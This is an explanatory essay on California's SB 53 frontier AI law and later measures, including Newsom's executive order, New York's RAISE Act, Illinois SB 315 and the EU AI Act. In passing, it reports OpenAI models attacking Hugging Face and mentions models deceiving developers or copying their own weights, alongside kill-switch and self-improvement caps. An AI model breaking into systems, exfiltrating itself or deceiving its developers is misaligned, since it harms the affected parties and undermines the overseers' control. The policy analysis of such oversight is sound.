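In August 2026, a month after its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The company wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

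The technology executive Darren Kimura told Quiroz-Gutierrez that these rules could also protect OpenAI's lead, because smaller rivals might struggle to afford them. OpenAI said that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". If the rules applied only to large frontier developers, they would mostly affect companies that could afford them. Kimura's concern would be much stronger if they applied to every frontier developer. A commercial motive would not make the proposal a bad one, since the proposal addresses the stage of development at which the attack happened.

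OpenAI still wanted uniform rules. Willing (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern AI* that the company now favored "compatible" state laws that could become the basis for a national framework.

Newsom's position changed too. In September 2026 he signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. It gave the Government Operations Agency until November 16 to advise on at least four possible changes to state law:

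1. placing independent verification organizations inside large developers' labs to carry out regular audits;
2. requiring independent verification of safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
3. requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
4. expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include more losses of control.

The proposals on audits and incidents would at least partly reverse the narrowing of SB 53 a year earlier. The order also set 2027 deadlines for carrying out two new laws, one on independent organizations that assess the safety of AI systems and one on AI auditors. Neither law by itself requires frontier developers to be audited.

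The agency's recommendations went beyond the four questions. The governor's announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), said the state should set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. It said the state should also be able to order an emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. SB 53 lets companies set their own safety standards, which they could no longer do if the Legislature adopted these proposals.

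The recommendations have no legal force, but Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had already drafted bills based on them (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*). He planned another executive order so that agencies could start preparing before the bills passed.

Around the same time, Attorney General Bonta and State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, which would set what CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* called "speed limits" on AI. The bill would limit the share of computing power that the five fastest-moving labs could devote to recursive self-improvement, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026). OES would adjust the limits every quarter, and the labs would have to submit monthly safety reports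 for independent verification.

*California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (KTVU, 2026) reported that on December 7, the day the new Legislature took office, lawmakers presented a package that included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, safety standards and emergency shutdown plans. Another proposal, the Assure Act, would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to model development (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*).

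These bills will fall mainly to Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra. In November, Becerra called the recommendations "a starting point that I will build on" and said he wanted the law to include independent verification, full incident reporting and "real shutdown authority". He could also call a special session, which would let new rules take effect immediately.

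## Whether it was the first

Whether SB 53 was the first US frontier AI safety law depends on what existed when Newsom signed it. Several governments had already acted on advanced AI by then. The table gives the dates of the measures closest to SB 53, including two state laws that followed it.

| Measure | Passed | Enacted | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US) | No vote in Congress | Issued October 30, 2023 | 2023, until its revocation on January 20, 2025 |
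| AI Act (EU) | Spring 2024 | June 13, 2024 | August 2, 2025, for general-purpose models |
| SB 1047 (California) | August 2024 | Vetoed | Never |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | December 26, 2024 | January 21, 2025 | January 22, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | June 2025 | December 19, 2025 | January 1, 2027 |
| **SB 53 (California)** | September 13, 2025 | September 29, 2025 | January 1, 2026 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | May 2026 | July 6, 2026 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |

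### Biden's executive order and the export rule

Among American measures, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 has the strongest competing claim to be first. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets the president demand information from private companies for national defense. Companies had to report to the Commerce Department on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The reports had to cover current and planned training, the protection of model weights, and the results of red-team tests. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that the order's compute threshold is still the reference point for most state bills.

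The White House said in January 2024 that it had used the act to compel these reports. So a binding federal rule on frontier AI safety, with the same threshold, existed well over a year before SB 53. But Congress never voted on it, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports but never finished it.

The executive order does not contradict Newsom's claim, which was about "legislation". Brookings' word "enforceable" is harder to defend, because the Defense Production Act provides for fines and prison for people who willfully withhold required information.

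In its last days, the Biden administration also issued an export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. It would have required a license to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations to much of the world. Companies were to start complying with most of it on May 15, 2025, but the Trump administration announced on May 13 that it was abandoning the rule. The rule dealt with who could obtain a model and had few provisions on how its developer should manage the risk of a catastrophe.

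### Earlier state laws on other kinds of AI

The claim would be false without the word "frontier", because Colorado enacted its AI Act in May 2024. That act aims to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, meaning those that help decide matters such as hiring, lending and housing. It applies to a frontier model only if someone uses the model for such decisions, and it can also apply to a small model that screens job applicants. Colorado had postponed the act's main requirements to June 2026 by the time Newsom signed SB 53.

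California had already enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. The Legislative Counsel's digest in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) describes that law, without naming it, as requiring developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data by January 1, 2026. AB 2013 applies to frontier models and many smaller ones, but it covers training data rather than what a model might do.

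Neither of these is a safety law in the usual sense. A New York law from May 2025 is a better counterexample to the headline "nation's first AI safety law". It requires companies that offer AI companions to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it took effect that November, before SB 53 did.

### Whether a disclosure law is a safety law

Critics who object to calling SB 53 a "safety" law can point to its title and the Legislature's statement of intent, which both refer to transparency. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine called it a disclosure law in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). On this view, a safety law has to require safer conduct, such as fitting a guard to a machine or keeping a dangerous product off the market. SB 53 does not require any particular test or safeguard, and it does not prohibit the release of any model.

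Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that large developers must follow the frameworks they publish. For example, a developer's framework might say it will not release a model that can help design a biological weapon until certain safeguards are in place. If the developer releases such a model without them, California can seek a fine even if nobody is hurt.

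States could already sue companies over broken promises under consumer protection law, usually by arguing that the promise had misled people. SB 53 removes the need for that argument. It also prevents a large developer from avoiding liability by promising nothing, since the framework has to address all ten topics. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by John Bailey for the American Enterprise Institute, defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

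SB 53's weakness is that it holds a company only to its current standards, which the company can lower. The company has to publish and justify the change, but the law does not let the state reject it.

"Safety law" is still a fair description of SB 53, because breaking a safety commitment violates the law. The term would be misleading only if readers took it to mean that California had decided how safe a model must be. Under that definition, the United States still has no frontier AI safety law, since New York and Illinois later copied SB 53's design. Both states put "safety" in the titles of their laws, so a title is a poor test of whether a law sets a required level of safety.

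### New York voted earlier

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before SB 53's final vote. SB 53 did not yet contain its rules on frontier developers, which Wiener added in July. He advertised a "first-in-the-nation" requirement that month, but this was a prediction, because Governor Kathy Hochul could still have signed the RAISE Act first.

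The New York bill was also stricter at that stage. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025) reported that the bill applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing power for such models. It would have barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul signed the bill on December 19, 2025, after negotiating changes that removed this ban and replaced most of the text, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* and the amended act. She signed the amendment on March 27, 2026.

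SB 53 was the first state frontier AI safety law to be enacted and the first to take effect. RAISE could be called first only if passing a legislature were enough, but by that test the first would be SB 1047, which passed about ten months before RAISE and never took effect. Enactment is the better test because a bill awaiting a governor's signature binds nobody, and it is also the test Newsom used.

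### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union enacted its AI Act more than fifteen months before Newsom signed SB 53. According to Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, but most of its rules were to apply later. The rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply on August 2, 2025, which was 58 days before the signing.

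The EU AI Act is not an American law, so it does not contradict "first-in-the-nation", but it does bind American companies. Article 2, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces as amended, covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. A San Francisco developer that released a new frontier model in Europe in September 2025 had legal duties under the Act to manage the model's risks, but none yet under SB 53.

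Two transitional rules weakened those duties at first. Providers of models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). The Commission also could not fine anyone until August 2, 2026, because the EU AI Act's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* delays the article on fines by a year. So for the first seven months of 2026, California could seek penalties against a frontier developer while the Commission could not. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the main delay was to the rules for high-risk AI systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

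Comparisons with SB 53 often confuse the EU AI Act with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a more detailed document that companies may choose to sign. Under Article 55 of the Act, following the Code is one way to demonstrate compliance. A company that does not sign, such as Meta, which refused, has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

| | SB 53 | EU AI Act (binding) | Code of Practice (voluntary) |
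|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Presumed above 10^25; the Commission can designate others | Same as the Act |
| Risks | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of a listed kind | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | Mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, plus others the company identifies |
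| Testing and safeguards | Describe an approach and follow it | Evaluate models and mitigate systemic risks | Detailed steps, including outside evaluation with some exceptions |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Publication | Framework and transparency reports, with redactions | Summary of training content | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to address risk |
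| Whistleblowers | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | The EU's general whistleblower directive | Examples of good practice |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own |

CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models were above 10^26 operations and around fifteen were between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU presumption therefore covered roughly six times as many of the counted models as SB 53's threshold did. The real numbers may well be higher, since developers often keep their training compute secret. Under Article 51, the Commission can also designate a smaller model that is just as capable, which addresses one of Newsom's objections to SB 1047 better than SB 53 does.

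The more important difference is that Article 55 directly requires providers to test their most advanced models, reduce systemic risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A developer can violate it by doing too little about a risk, even if it has kept every promise it made. The fines can also be much larger. For a company with annual turnover of $10 billion, a 3 percent fine is $300 million, as much as the maximum penalties for 300 violations of SB 53.

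SB 53 may cover models used only inside a company more fully than the EU AI Act does. The EU Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so it is debatable how far the EU duties cover a model that only its developer uses. SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess and manage the risks of internal use and to send summaries to the state.

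The EU whistleblower directive protects a wide range of workers, including contractors, but mainly when they report breaches of EU law. SB 53 protects far fewer people, though they can report a catastrophic danger even if it breaks no rule.

CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any state law, and the texts of the laws support this. However, it gets some details of SB 53 wrong. It says the law would apply from January 2027, which is a year too late, and it defines FLOPs as operations per second, although the statute uses the total number of operations in training. It also says SB 53 covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, but the law also covers a lower tier of developers, which has lighter duties.

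### The first law to require public safety frameworks

SB 53 has a good claim to be the first law in the world to require companies to publish a safety framework. The EU AI Act does not require this. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists a public summary of training content among the duties of all providers, while the technical documentation goes to regulators on request. Signatories to the Code of Practice agree to write a framework and give it to the Commission's AI Office, but they publish only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce a systemic risk. CSIS treats publication as common to all nine frameworks it compares, which is true only if voluntary documents and conditional summaries count.

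SB 53 appears to be the first law anywhere to require frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. Biden's executive order required companies to report to the Commerce Department rather than publicly. SB 1047 would have required companies to publish a redacted safety protocol, but Newsom vetoed it. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act almost three months after Newsom signed SB 53. In the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024, leading AI companies promised to publish frameworks, but no law required them to.

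Wiener's narrower "world-first" claim, about reporting AI systems that deceive their developers, also looks sound. The EU Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, whereas SB 53's deception clause requires no harm. The Code partly overlaps with that clause, since signatories agree to report a model that copies its own weights out of the company's systems, but this commitment is voluntary.

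South Korea's AI Basic Act challenges only the broader claim that SB 53 was the first such law in the world. The National Assembly passed it in December 2024, and it became law eight months before SB 53 but took effect three weeks after it. The act requires developers of systems above a compute threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations, to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. They submit the results to the science ministry but do not have to publish them. The government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

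The broadest version of the claim, in Keen's article, is false because the European and South Korean acts both became law before SB 53.

### The laws that followed in New York and Illinois

New York's amended law is largely a copy of SB 53. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's definitions almost word for word, and both states' legislatures begin by finding that their own state "is leading the world in artificial intelligence innovation". The main differences are in enforcement:

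- Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining, or having good reason to believe, that one has occurred.
- Fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations.
- Large developers must file a statement identifying their main owners before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, and must help pay for a new office in the Department of Financial Services.
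- That office can write regulations, including further reporting requirements, without going back to the legislature.

RAISE has no whistleblower section. CSIS calls this a missed opportunity, since such protections cost little and can give early warning of a danger.

Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House in May 2026. Dougherty's (2026) *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6. It has the same thresholds as the other two laws, and New York's larger fines and 72-hour deadline. CSIS lists the usual Illinois deadline as 15 days, but the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets it at 72 hours.

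Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says that Illinois also goes beyond California by requiring an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors. SB 53 already requires all three.

The main innovation is the annual independent audit, which California's Legislature had dropped from SB 53. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The law firm Cooley (2026) suggests that this may be the next phase of AI regulation, with governments asking for outside verification as well as disclosure.

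The audit covers compliance with the Act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including whether the company follows its own framework. It does not assess whether the framework is strict enough, so a company with modest commitments could pass. The Illinois and New York laws would not clearly have required OpenAI to report an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because both states adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident.
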